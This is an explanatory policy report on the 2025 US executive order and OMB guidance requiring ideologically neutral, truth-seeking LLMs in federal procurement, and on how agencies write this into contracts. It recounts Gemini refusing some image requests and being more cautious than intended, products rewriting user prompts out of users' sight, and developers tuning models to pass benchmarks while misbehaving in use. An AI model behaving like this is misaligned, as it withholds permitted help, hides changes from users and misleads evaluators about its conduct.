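# Ideological-neutrality requirements for AI models bought by the US government, and what they mean for safety

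## What does it mean for the government to demand a neutral AI model?

On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which restricts the large language models that US federal agencies may buy. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is trained on large amounts of text to answer prompts in ordinary language. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), contains two "Unbiased AI Principles". Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy and objectivity first, and admits uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means that the model is a nonpartisan tool and that its developer does not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

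An executive order directs government agencies and does not regulate companies. Trump wrote in this one that Washington should be "hesitant" about setting rules for how commercially sold models work. The order affects companies through purchasing, because a company that wants federal business has to accept the terms. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued instructions to agencies in December 2025. Its director, Russell Vought (2025), gave the aim in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* as reliable outputs free of "harmful ideological biases or social agendas".

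### Where a model's leanings come from

Several steps shape how a model responds to political questions, and different people control them. The question "Are voter ID laws fair?" can illustrate each step.

Part of the answer lies in court rulings, which are mixed. *Private Again* (2026), a law article about AI agents and anonymity, lists the main ones in a footnote. In 2016, one federal appeals court found that Texas's law had a discriminatory effect on minority voters, and another found that North Carolina had acted with discriminatory intent. But the Supreme Court had upheld Indiana's law in 2008, and in 2014 a third appeals court held that an unequal effect alone does not violate the Voting Rights Act. The rest of the answer depends on whether a person takes "fair" to mean, say, equal burdens on different groups of voters or one rule for everybody.

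**Training text.** A developer first trains the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 sentence openings to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". A base model prompted about voter ID could likewise produce a civil-rights pamphlet or a conservative op-ed, depending on the wording of the prompt.

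The mix of documents probably matters too. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training text of three openly documented models and used other LLMs to sort it by political leaning. The great majority of documents had none. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, with ratios of 1.66 to 2.55 in the text for the first stage of training and as high as 6.29 in the text for later training. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data and in the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.88.

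That figure is high, but it is calculated from only eight data points per model, and the researchers do not claim that it proves causation. They took their test statements from European voting-advice questionnaires, and election law was not among the eight issues, so the study provides no direct evidence about voter ID. On law and order, perhaps the closest issue, most of the datasets and models showed hardly any lean.

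In later training, developers turn the base model into an assistant. They give it example answers to imitate, then pairs of answers in which human raters, or another model following written rules, have marked the better one. This stage includes safety training, in which the model learns to refuse, or handle carefully, requests that could cause harm. The model would answer the plain question about voter ID, but it should refuse to write a flyer that misleads voters about which ID to bring.

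In Tam's test, later training completely changed how Llama answered. It called abortion "a complex and sensitive topic" and gave arguments on each side, and it gave a dry description of the Medicare for All proposal. A question about voter ID would probably get supporters' reasons and then opponents'. Tam also examined a direction in the model's internal activity that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democrats. The range of scores along that direction shrank more than fourfold, but the direction was still there, and in earlier work researchers had intensified partisan content by pushing the model along it. Tam calls the neutrality "functional, not structural". Tam tested one small model from 2024, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to the large commercial models that agencies buy.

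Later training does not produce balance by default either. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. They built training sets that ran from all-Republican to all-Democratic in steps of ten percentage points, and trained three small models on them. On questions that the training covered, the models leaned further to one side than their data did, whichever sequence of methods the researchers used. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the exaggeration but did not remove the lean. Training on balanced data did not always correct it either. In a follow-up on one of the models, a second round of imitation training on a balanced set brought the model back to the middle, but preference training on the same set left it close to where it had started.

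Training on a seemingly unrelated subject can also change a model's political answers. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one version of a model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become liberal and the second conservative. Both versions' political answers moved well away from the original model's, but they mostly resembled each other and didn't clearly favour either party. This complicates any rule that depends on what a developer intentionally built in.

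After training, the developer or the customer can add a **system prompt**, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. An instruction to summarize the court rulings and withhold a verdict would immediately change the voter ID answer, without retraining. *Google's AI problems expose deeper industry dilemma* (Albergotti, 2024) describes a system prompt that Dylan Patel of the publication SemiAnalysis extracted from ChatGPT, which included the instruction that "all of the same occupation should not be the same gender or race". Some products also rewrite the user's prompt before the model receives it, without the user knowing.

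**Output filters** are separate software that can check the question or the draft answer and block it. A user who asks about voter ID might then see only a message that the service does not discuss elections. According to the Indian magazine Open, Gemini gave a hedged answer in 2024 when asked whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist, but declined to answer the same question about Trump and pointed to the coming US election. A user cannot tell from outside whether a filter, a system prompt or training produced such a refusal.

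A model's answers can also depend on who is asking. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) found that information about a user's identity could meaningfully change a model's answers, despite the guardrails that companies had put around the election. A self-described Republican and a self-described Democrat may well get different accounts of voter ID from the same model on the same day.

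Developers' usage limits are a different kind of control. They are rules on what customers may do with a model, usually in an acceptable use policy or a contract. For example, a developer might forbid customers from using its model to discourage people from voting, and that rule would apply even if the model did not refuse to write messages for that purpose.

In *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*, Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher (2026) note that people already govern a model's social judgments through such things as training objectives, system prompts and use policies, and conclude that there is "no neutral default". Ceron and colleagues also think real political neutrality is impossible, since giving every opinion equal room would mean including defenses of Nazism. Both groups are right if neutrality means the absence of any value judgment, because somebody has to decide which views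 on voter ID deserve a hearing. But Tam's before-and-after comparison shows that a developer can get a model to treat contested questions even-handedly most of the time, and a government buyer can ask for that.

### How the government buys

The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)* (2024) calls the US government the largest buyer of goods and services in the world, and the Department of Defense the largest buyer among its agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Federal Procurement Process and Resources* (2023) sets out the steps of an ordinary purchase. An agency works out what it needs and posts a solicitation, a public request for offers, on the website SAM.gov. Companies respond, and agency staff evaluate the offers. The Federal Acquisition Regulation contains the rules for most of this process. The Congressional Research Service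 explains that it also supplies standard wording, called provisions in solicitations and clauses in contracts. A neutrality requirement has to be in a clause to bind the winning company, because provisions apply only while companies are competing.

The company that signs the contract may not have trained the model. A vendor can be a reseller, or an integrator that builds the model into a larger system, and it must then make the government a promise about another company's training decisions. To do that, it has to get assurances, and probably documents, from the developer. Agencies can also order through umbrella contracts run by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, so one clause in a GSA contract can apply to a great many offices. *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* (Neenan and Fiorentino, 2026) lists agencies' growing spending through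 GSA and the administration's continuing overhaul of the acquisition rules as matters for Congress to consider.

When a vendor fails to perform, the agency can terminate the contract for default, which is called termination "for cause" in commercial purchases. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Rights and Responsibilities of Parties to Federal Procurement Contracts* lists this among the standard remedies. The government can also terminate a contract for its own convenience, even if the vendor has done nothing wrong, and the Congressional Research Service considers this arguably the government's most significant contractual tool. Termination for cause is worse for the vendor because it puts the vendor at fault. Under Trump's order, a vendor that breaches the neutrality terms and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time also pays for decommissioning the model.

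Terms like these can change products that the government never buys. In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the law firm Arnold & Porter told clients that developers would have to adjust the guardrails on the models they sell to the government. Training a frontier model is expensive, so a developer would rather train one than keep separate federal and public editions. If it makes the adjustment in training, everyone gets the changed model, but hardly anyone else would notice a system prompt written only for government customers.

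### The three incidents behind the order

Trump justified the requirement with three examples but named no company. All three match episodes in February 2024 involving one consumer product, Google's Gemini chatbot, although the order's wording ("one major AI model", "another AI model") suggests more than one model was involved. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, lists the Gemini episodes as a single incident with 35 reports.

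The order's first example is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers. Morris (2024) reported in Fortune on February 22 that social media users had begun posting such pictures the day before, and that Google had paused the Gemini feature that produced them. *Why Google's 'woke' AI problem won't be an easy fix*, a BBC article by Kleinman, also describes Gemini pictures that showed German soldiers of the Second World War as a Black man and an Asian woman. Google did not dispute these reports, and in the company's own account, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) blamed two faults. Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people without allowing for cases that "should clearly not show a range", and the model had become far more cautious than the company intended.

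The incident is real, but Trump's explanation, that the developer had trained the model to put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy, is less certain. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* traced the results to Gemini rewriting users' prompts to add diversity, and Albergotti cites a Bloomberg report with the same finding. If so, much of the fault lay in hidden instructions, which a company can change far more easily than training. The pictures also came from Imagen 2, an image generator, whereas the order's main requirement covers language models. Axios, in *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024), got the same kind of errors from Meta's Imagine tool, and Crouse (2025), in *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government*, read the order's example as covering both companies.

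The second example is a refusal to make images celebrating white people's achievements. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* describes a matching case. Reporters asked Gemini for images celebrating the diversity and achievements of white people, and it refused, giving the reason that media had long favoured them. It complied when the request was about Black, Native American or Asian people. The reporters repeated their tests and got similar answers each time.

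Fox Business' *Racial bias in artificial intelligence* then put the same request to other chatbots. Microsoft's Copilot also failed only for white people, so it too would fit the order's description. ChatGPT drew people for the other groups but drew a DNA helix among planets and paintbrushes for white people. Meta AI complied for every group but refused to name significant white people in American history. Products from four companies had the problem in different forms, which looks more like crude attempts to avoid offence than a shared design. Journalists ran these tests informally over a few days and did not count how often each answer occurred.

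The third example comes from a post on X of February 24, 2024. A user had asked Gemini whether it would be okay to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a prominent transgender woman, to stop a nuclear apocalypse. According to The Week's *Elon Musk slams Google over Gemini AI's answer on misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* (2024), the reply began, "No, one should not misgender Caitlyn Jenner to prevent a nuclear apocalypse". Gemini went on to call the question complex and without an easy answer, a passage that the conservative magazine The New American reproduced but the order omits. Jenner said she would not mind being misgendered in those circumstances. After Elon Musk called the reply alarming, another user got almost the same words from Grok, the chatbot that Musk promotes as anti-woke. The Daily Dot (2024) reported this and noted that other people who tried Grok got more nuanced replies.

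Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that some of Gemini's responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable", so the complaint was not only partisan. But none of the three episodes involved a federal agency, and all happened about seventeen months before Trump signed the order.

### The Action Plan and the order of 2020

Trump had already called for AI systems free of ideological bias and engineered social agendas in Executive Order 14179, which he signed in January 2025, in the first week of his second term. Its main concern, however, was American leadership. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025) summarized the order's purpose as "global AI dominance" and responsible innovation.

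The purchasing idea appeared in the administration's AI Action Plan, which came out on the same day as Executive Order 14319. The plan, which AGORA reproduces online as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends that the government contract only with developers of frontier LLMs who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It also recommends that federal researchers test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that companies use to find and manage the risks of their AI systems.

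The NIST revision affects even companies that don't sell to the government. Arnold & Porter warned that firms relying on the framework may have to supplement it if they still want protection against the risks it would no longer cover. Developers' safety teams also work on misinformation for reasons unrelated to diversity policy. The plan set no date for the change.

Trump described the 2025 order as "building on" Executive Order 13960, which he signed in December 2020 (Federal Register, 2020). Under the earlier order's nine principles, agencies' use of AI should be lawful and respectful of the nation's values, purposeful, accurate, safe, understandable, traceable, regularly monitored, transparent and accountable. Both orders call for accuracy, but the 2020 order does not mention political neutrality. It refers repeatedly to civil rights and civil liberties, terms that do not appear in the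 2025 order.

The two orders also put the burden on different people. In 2020 Trump told agencies to list their AI uses, check them against the principles, and fix or retire any that fell short. His 2025 order tests the developer's choices and makes the vendor pay for failing. Agencies have to work with both, since the OMB guidance operates in parallel with the 2020 order, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. The 2020 order, however, excluded the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. The 2025 order includes the military departments in its definition of an agency and leaves it to OMB to make exceptions for national security systems, a legal category covering government information systems for intelligence, military command and weapons.

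## What do the 2025 order and its guidance require of agencies and vendors?

Executive Order 14319 directs the heads of federal agencies to buy LLMs only if they were "developed in accordance with" the two Unbiased AI Principles. Trump gave OMB 120 days to work out the practical details. Vought signed the resulting memo, M-26-04, on December 11, 2025, three weeks late. The order sets the standard and the penalty, and the memo specifies which purchases are covered and which documents agencies must collect, but neither includes a test that models must pass.

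### The wording of the two principles

The order's truth-seeking principle, as published in the Federal Register, requires LLMs to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must also put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first, and admit it when the reliable evidence on a question has gaps or points in different directions.

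Read literally, this would rule out every model on the market, since all of them sometimes get facts wrong. Trump allowed for that by telling OMB to "account for technical limitations". The phrase "developed in accordance with" also suggests that compliance depends on how the developer built the model, not on each answer it gives. But another part of the order requires contracts to state that the LLM itself must comply, so a vendor can't be sure that careful development would excuse repeated false answers.

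Ideological neutrality requires LLMs to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bans them from manipulating their answers to suit "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not "intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers, with two exceptions: judgments that the user's prompt calls for, and judgments that are "readily accessible" to the user.

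The words "intentionally encode" narrow the developer's duty considerably. A company that writes a system prompt telling its model to favour one party's view of voter ID laws has clearly encoded a judgment on purpose. A lean that the model picked up from web text, or by accident as in Terry's experiment with sports teams, seems to fall outside the ban. The hard case is a developer whose own tests reveal a lean and who sells the model anyway. Neither Trump nor Vought defined "intentionally", so the vendor could argue that tolerating a lean is different from encoding one, and the agency could argue that it is not.

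"Ideological" has no definition either, though Trump did list what he counts as DEI in an AI model, including the "incorporation of concepts" like unconscious bias and systemic racism. A strict official could object to a model trained to present unconscious bias as an established finding, even if the developer thought it was only following the psychology literature.

The exception for prompted judgments is easy to apply, because a model can write a speech against voter ID laws if the user asks for one. The exception for "readily accessible" judgments is less clear. It could mean that the user can see the judgment in the answer itself or look it up in a published document. Trump's instructions to OMB support the second reading, because they describe the principle as a requirement to be "transparent about ideological judgments" and let vendors meet it by disclosing the system prompt, specifications,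 evaluations or similar documents.

Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, said in an Associated Press story that appeared as The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) that the order "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda" as long as the developer discloses how it intentionally guides the model. His reading fits the order's sentence about developers, but the ban on manipulating responses has no exception for disclosure. In practice, disclosure may also not reach the end user, because the vendor gives its documents to a contracting office and someone else may use the model.

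Vought copied both principles into his memo almost word for word, but dropped "such as DEI" after "ideological dogmas". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) noted that the word "woke" appears in the memo only in the order's title, and that the rest reads more like the government's approach to high-risk contracts. An OMB memo cannot amend an executive order, but the omission can change contracts, because an official who copies the principles from the memo will produce a clause that names no ideology and applies equally to a model with a conservative slant. Vendors still have reason to keep DEI in mind, because David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had said that the order was mainly aimed at it.

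### Which purchases the rules cover

The memo applies to executive departments, military departments, independent agencies and wholly owned government corporations. It covers any LLM they procure, however they plan to use or modify it, including one inside a larger software product. Vought leaves some room for judgment, noting in a footnote that truth-seeking will probably matter more than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

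The largest exemption is for national security systems. NIST reproduces the legal definition, which covers systems that handle classified information or are involved in intelligence, code-breaking and related work, military command, or weapons. It also covers systems critical to directly carrying out military or intelligence missions, except routine administrative and business applications such as payroll, logistics and personnel management. The Department of Defense therefore cannot claim the exemption for an ordinary office chatbot just because soldiers use it. Vought encourages agencies to follow the memo even for exempt systems where practicable.

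Agencies also don't have to apply the requirements to models they acquire under a free, open-source license, although they should check such models against the principles before using them. The memo doesn't cover a contractor's incidental use of AI for its own administration, so a consulting firm whose staff choose to draft emails with a chatbot, for example, doesn't have to prove that the chatbot is neutral. Nor does the memo cover agencies' regulation of AI in the wider economy or their work on testing standards for general use.

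Vought expects an agency that builds its own model to document the model's training, evaluation, controls and handling of user feedback. For image and voice generators, agencies should use the guidance "where practicable" to decide which documents to request. Crowell & Moring found this flexibility notable, given that Trump had justified the order partly by complaining about pictures.

New solicitations and orders for LLMs had to include the neutrality terms from the day of the memo. The requirement is weaker for existing contracts, to which agencies "should, to the extent practicable" add the terms, at the latest before they use an option to extend the contract. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Defense did not issue its contract templates until October (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*), and GSA released its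 own AI clause at about the same time (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). The memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB extends it. The order has no expiry date, so agencies would still have to buy only compliant models after the memo's instructions on how to do so expired.

### What a vendor has to hand over

Agencies must request four things from every vendor of an LLM:

- the developer's acceptable use policy
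- a model, system or data card, a document that typically summarizes the training process, known risks and their mitigations, and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to send feedback to the vendor about outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough

Large developers can easily provide all of this, since they will already have published most of it. The first item matters somewhat for safety because it usually contains the developer's usage limits. In the memo, Vought treats it as ordinary product documentation and does not tell vendors to remove those limits.

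If the planned use calls for it, the agency may ask for more. Vought suggests this particularly for chatbots that serve the public. The optional list includes:

- steps in training that affect how factual the model's answers are
- system prompts, especially instructions for questions where the evidence is incomplete or open to interpretation
- the types of output that content moderation and safety filters block
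- red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) aimed at bias
- the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics
- any training or development that took place outside the United States, and in which country
- changes that the developer made to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one
- controls for the customer, such as adjustable system instructions or a feature that makes the model cite its sources
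- filters, prompts or further training that a reseller has added to somebody else's model

Kraus (2025), in *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order*, notes that the item on other governments' rules covers state regulations as well as foreign ones. A developer that changed its model to comply with a state law on algorithmic discrimination might have to tell a federal buyer about the change.

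The item on safety filters is a request for information, and the memo doesn't ban any filter or limit refusals. But an agency learns from the disclosures what the model won't do, and an official who dislikes one of those restrictions can choose another product. Vought allows agencies to use the disclosures to compare offers if the solicitation says so. A developer might therefore hesitate to add a filter on, say, election misinformation, even though no rule forbids it.

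Vought also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine a model's output. Companies guard their weights closely, and GovExec (2025) reported that OMB held listening sessions with industry before issuing the memo.

### What happens when a requirement is "material"

Vought advises agencies to identify the relevant disclosure requirements in the contract as "material to eligibility and payment". He says this is meant to support termination for default when a vendor refuses to correct a problem. Crowell & Moring warn of wider consequences, including protests by competing bidders and exclusion from future federal work. They also point to the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, which the memo does not mention.

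Under the U.S. Code's *False claims* provisions, a company is liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for payment or knowingly makes a false statement that is material to one. It owes three times the government's losses plus a civil penalty. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth and does not require intent to defraud. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf, so an engineer who knew that a developer had falsified a bias report could bring a case.

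Under the theory of implied certification, a contractor can also be liable if it requests payment while hiding that it has broken an important requirement. K&L Gates' *The Expanding False Claims Act* (2026) traces this theory to a 2016 Supreme Court ruling in a case about a health provider that billed Medicaid for treatment by unqualified staff.

Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), a company's liability depends on whether it knowingly violated a requirement that it knew was material to the government's decision to pay, whatever the government called that requirement. If an agency knows of a violation and still pays in full, its payment is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

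The law firm Fox Rothschild (2026) has applied this reasoning to a similar contract clause. In March 2026 Trump ordered agencies to add a clause against discriminatory DEI activities to their contracts, in which the contractor agrees that compliance is material under the False Claims Act. Fox Rothschild doubts that this wording is enough by itself. The firm thinks the government would have to show that it cares about the clause, for instance by auditing contractors or refusing to pay them, though no court has yet ruled on the question. If the firm is right, the label in Vought's memo is even weaker, because the memo doesn't name the Act.

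User reports could help either the government or the vendor. McCarter & English's *Flag On The Field* warns contractors that their exposure grows when federal users report violations through the channels the memo requires. But if an agency receives many complaints about a chatbot and keeps paying for it, the vendor also has a good defense.

A lawsuit claiming only that a model is not neutral would be hard to win. Fina and Suzor (2025) list several obstacles in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*. Agencies accept some inaccuracy when they buy AI, so it is difficult to show that a flaw would have stopped them from paying. A company can argue that a bias emerged without its knowledge. By the time of the lawsuit, the model may no longer exist in the form the agency bought.

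A legal case is much easier to build on a false document. Suppose a vendor reports that its model treated both parties alike across a thousand paired prompts, but its internal records show that the model clearly favored one. The statement is false, the company knew it, and the agency asked for the result to decide whether to buy. Vought's passage on materiality also refers specifically to the two lists of disclosures. The legal risk therefore comes mostly from what vendors write about their models, so a cautious vendor will probably write less.

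Companies may take these requirements more or less seriously depending on who enforces them. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes broad efforts by the administration to use the Act for "its policy and political goals". A company may settle or change its product to avoid a case it would have won.

### A public chatbot bought through a reseller

Suppose a federal benefits agency wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about eligibility. A reseller offers one that runs on a commercial developer's LLM, with the reseller's own system prompt and filter added.

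The memo clearly covers the purchase, so the agency puts neutrality terms in the solicitation and requests the four basic items. The reseller can write a user guide and open a feedback inbox. It has to get the acceptable use policy and the model card from the developer, but both are probably on the developer's website.

Because the chatbot will serve the public, the agency decides to ask for more. The reseller readily provides its own prompt and filter settings, but it does not have the developer's system prompt or bias test results. Vought recognizes that getting such information depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate through a distributor. He tells agencies to "consider these nuances" but does not say what to do if the developer refuses. The agency can accept the public model card or pick another product, and under time pressure it may well accept the card.

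Some months later, an employee notices that the chatbot argues against a proposed cut in benefits whenever someone asks about it, and reports this through the agency's new procedure. The memo requires that procedure only for "agency users", so an applicant who noticed the same thing might be able to report it only to the vendor's inbox.

If the chatbot sides with beneficiaries because a line in the reseller's system prompt tells it to, the reseller can delete that line the same day. The line was probably a violation because somebody wrote it on purpose and the applicants using the chatbot could not see it, although the agency had a copy. If the bias came from the developer's training, the reseller can't retrain the model, but it can add an instruction to describe the arguments without endorsing one. The developer may not have encoded the bias intentionally, but the agency could still object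 that the chatbot was not a neutral tool.

If the reseller refuses to act, the agency can end the contract for default and charge the reseller for removing the system. The reseller would have to pay even if the developer caused the problem, which is why Crowell & Moring advise vendors to check that their agreements pass the federal terms on to suppliers. A developer that knowingly gave the reseller invented test results could be liable even if it never signed a government contract, because the False Claims Act also applies to anyone who causes a false statement.

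### Can documents show that a model complies?

At every stage of that purchase, the agency relied on what the companies told it. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, considers this the design's main weakness and argues that the government cannot leave testing to the companies that benefit from the results. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), she notes that developers can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks while it still misbehaves in ordinary use. More than 20 public purchasing professionals she interviewed wanted independent evaluations.

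An April 2025 OMB memo on buying AI requires independent evaluation, according to Hickok, while M-26-04 doesn't mention it. Vought wrote M-26-04 to complement the April memo, so the requirement presumably still stands. But an official using the neutrality checklist would find only the vendor's own tests there.

Hickok also objects that the memo sets no minimum level of detail for model cards. Her example is Grok, from Musk's company xAI. xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, then published a model card in which it acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful account of its response. The updated card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". An agency that requested and received that card would have met the memo's model card requirement.

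Her complaint about existing contracts is harder to answer. Most of the big developers had signed federal deals before the memo, and she calls the words "to the extent practicable" a "massive loophole". xAI, for instance, signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 at $0.42 per agency. The loophole narrows when a contract comes up for extension, but until then an agency can decide that a change is impracticable and doesn't have to explain the decision publicly. Prices that low also weaken the False Claims Act as a deterrent. Triple damages on 42 cents come to $1.26, so unless the government could prove other losses, a vendor would have more to fear from the penalty and exclusion.

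Hickok is less convincing when she says user complaints go to the vendor and not to the government. That is true of the feedback inbox, but Vought also requires agencies to give their own staff a way to report violations. He doesn't require anyone to publish the reports, so her broader point about public scrutiny holds.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI vendors describe their products on a form with 23 open questions, which a coalition of US state and local governments sends them. The researchers scored 39 completed forms on a three-point scale and interviewed 19 people who wrote or used them. Vendors did best at explaining what their tools were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one reported no performance results,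 although 18 of those named a performance measure.

Several vendors told the researchers they saw the form as a chance to stand out from competitors. Some officials also wanted vendors to use it that way and had little interest in technical detail.

These forms were voluntary and often public, and the vendors in the interviews mostly worked for small companies. The federal documents may turn out better, because a federal contract gives the buyer far more leverage, particularly if a false answer could end the contract, and a large developer has more test results to share. But both approaches suffer from open-ended questions and a shortage of staff who can interpret the answers. Kuehnert and colleagues did find one benefit of the forms. A vague answer gave officials something to ask about, and vendors disclosed more once they trusted the agency, which helps a buyer who has the time and knowledge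 to follow up.

System prompts raise a separate problem because a model may not follow them. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviews 287 papers on such instructions and uses Trump's order and Vought's memo as a case study. Some of the papers report that written instructions reliably reduce unsafe or biased answers, while others find that models lose track of them in long conversations, break explicit rules, or respond differently when the instructions are reordered. Companies also change their prompts often, and several companies may add instructions to one product. The researchers warn of a "false sense of control" if officials treat a prompt's text as proof of the model's behavior.

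System prompts come up in three of the memo's four categories of optional disclosure, all except the one on evaluating models. An agency could request both a system prompt and a set of bias tests, but the memo contains no instruction to check one against the other.

The criticism applies more to truth-seeking than to neutrality. A system prompt with the instruction "be accurate" is almost no evidence that the model is accurate. But the neutrality principle depends partly on what the developer intended, and a system prompt is good evidence of that. If a federal buyer had been able to read the hidden instructions that reportedly produced Gemini's historical pictures, it would have found the problem at once. A harmless prompt is much weaker evidence, because the developer could have trained the same ideological judgment into the model.

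Supporters of the light approach reply that a stricter one would be worse. Trump told OMB to "avoid over-prescription" and to let vendors comply in different ways. Chilson called the result "pretty light touch, frankly", and rejected comparisons with China, whose regulators audit models and make companies filter banned subjects. He said the order neither requires nor forbids any particular output. The day after Trump signed it, OpenAI said its existing work on objectivity already made ChatGPT consistent with the order, which suggests that at least one large company was not very worried about it.

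Others think the order puts pressure on companies even though it doesn't require any particular output. Jim Secreto, a Commerce Department official under President Biden, told the Associated Press that the government was taking a "softer but still coercive route", in which companies would censor themselves to keep their contracts. Analysts at R Street, a free-market think tank, took a middle position. They thought the order's flexibility could restrain overzealous officials, but they worried about undefined terms whose meaning could change with each administration, and about the cost to developers of guessing what an agency would find objectionable.

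Both sides have a point. Vagueness protects vendors from a government definition of neutrality, but it leaves them exposed to the opinion of whichever official reads their documents. Hickok's demand for independent tests would not necessarily make the government the judge of every political question. OMB could have required vendors to report results from a common set of tests, run by an outside evaluator, without setting a passing score. Agencies could then have compared results across vendors instead of relying on whatever each company chose to write. Choosing the questions would still be political, but the choice would be open to inspection.

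## How have civilian agencies written neutrality into contracts?

Civilian agencies have turned the two Unbiased AI Principles into very different contract terms. The Energy Department wrote a detailed clause that bases compliance on the model's behavior. The Interior Department told its contracting officers to require compliance but gave them no wording. GSA, whose contracts many other agencies use, published two drafts and then removed most of the neutrality language from its final text.

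### The Energy Department's clause

On May 8, 2026, the Energy Department sent its contracting officers an acquisition letter on implementing Vought's memo, with a contract clause attached. Officers must use the clause when AI is a "predominant function" of what the department is buying, and should add it to existing contracts where practicable. The letter doesn't yet cover management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run most of the national laboratories, so much of the department's scientific work falls outside the clause for now. The department says applying the policy to research is complex and promises more guidance.

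The Department of Energy's clause defines ideological neutrality by how the system behaves. By default, the system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Trump's order forbids developers to encode partisan judgments intentionally, but in the department's clause the word "intentionally" appears only in a narrower ban on partisan framing in answers to ordinary informational questions. If a model systematically described one party's energy policies more warmly because its training text did, the contractor would be in breach even though nobody chose that pattern.

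The neutral default applies "absent a user's explicit request for a particular perspective", so a staff member can still ask for a speech in favor of a pipeline. The order also exempts judgments that the user can readily see. The Energy Department repeats this exception in its letter's definitions but leaves it out of the clause, which is the part a contractor signs. Chilson reads the order as allowing a developer to build in an ideological agenda if it discloses how, but that reading would be little help to an Energy contractor.

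"Viewpoint" is the most troublesome word in the definition. An accurate answer about whether vaccines cause autism disadvantages people who believe they do. The same clause requires systems to be "oriented toward generating factual, grounded, and accurate outputs", and Energy doesn't rank the two principles. A sensible official would apply neutrality to disputes about values and to questions the evidence hasn't settled. But another official could call the consistent rejection of a popular false claim systematic disfavor, and the contractor would have only the truth-seeking paragraph to cite in its defense.

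The Energy Department also requires contractors to test for bias, keep the tests up to date and hand over summary results on request. Where feasible, they must use paired-prompt tests, which give a model the same task from two opposed political sides and compare the answers. A tester might ask for one essay supporting a carbon tax and one opposing it, then check whether the model wrote both equally well. Contractors must also compare ambiguous prompts with straightforward ones, presumably to see whether the model fills the gaps in a vague question with a political assumption.

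The Department of Energy requires the tests to cover demographic bias too. A contractor might check whether a model rates the same résumé lower under a different name. Some vendors may have wondered whether such testing was still welcome, since Trump's order treats several ideas from diversity training as distortions. The department defines bias as "systematic prejudice or unfairness in AI outcomes" and connects it to the government's duty to serve all citizens equitably.

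The clause is less clear about who chooses the questions. It refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which looks like two drafts run together. The contractor might propose the tests for approval, or the department might write them. Neither the letter nor the clause sets a passing score. In the letter, Energy mentions "independent testing", which Hickok found missing from Vought's memo, but the clause assigns evaluation to the contractor.

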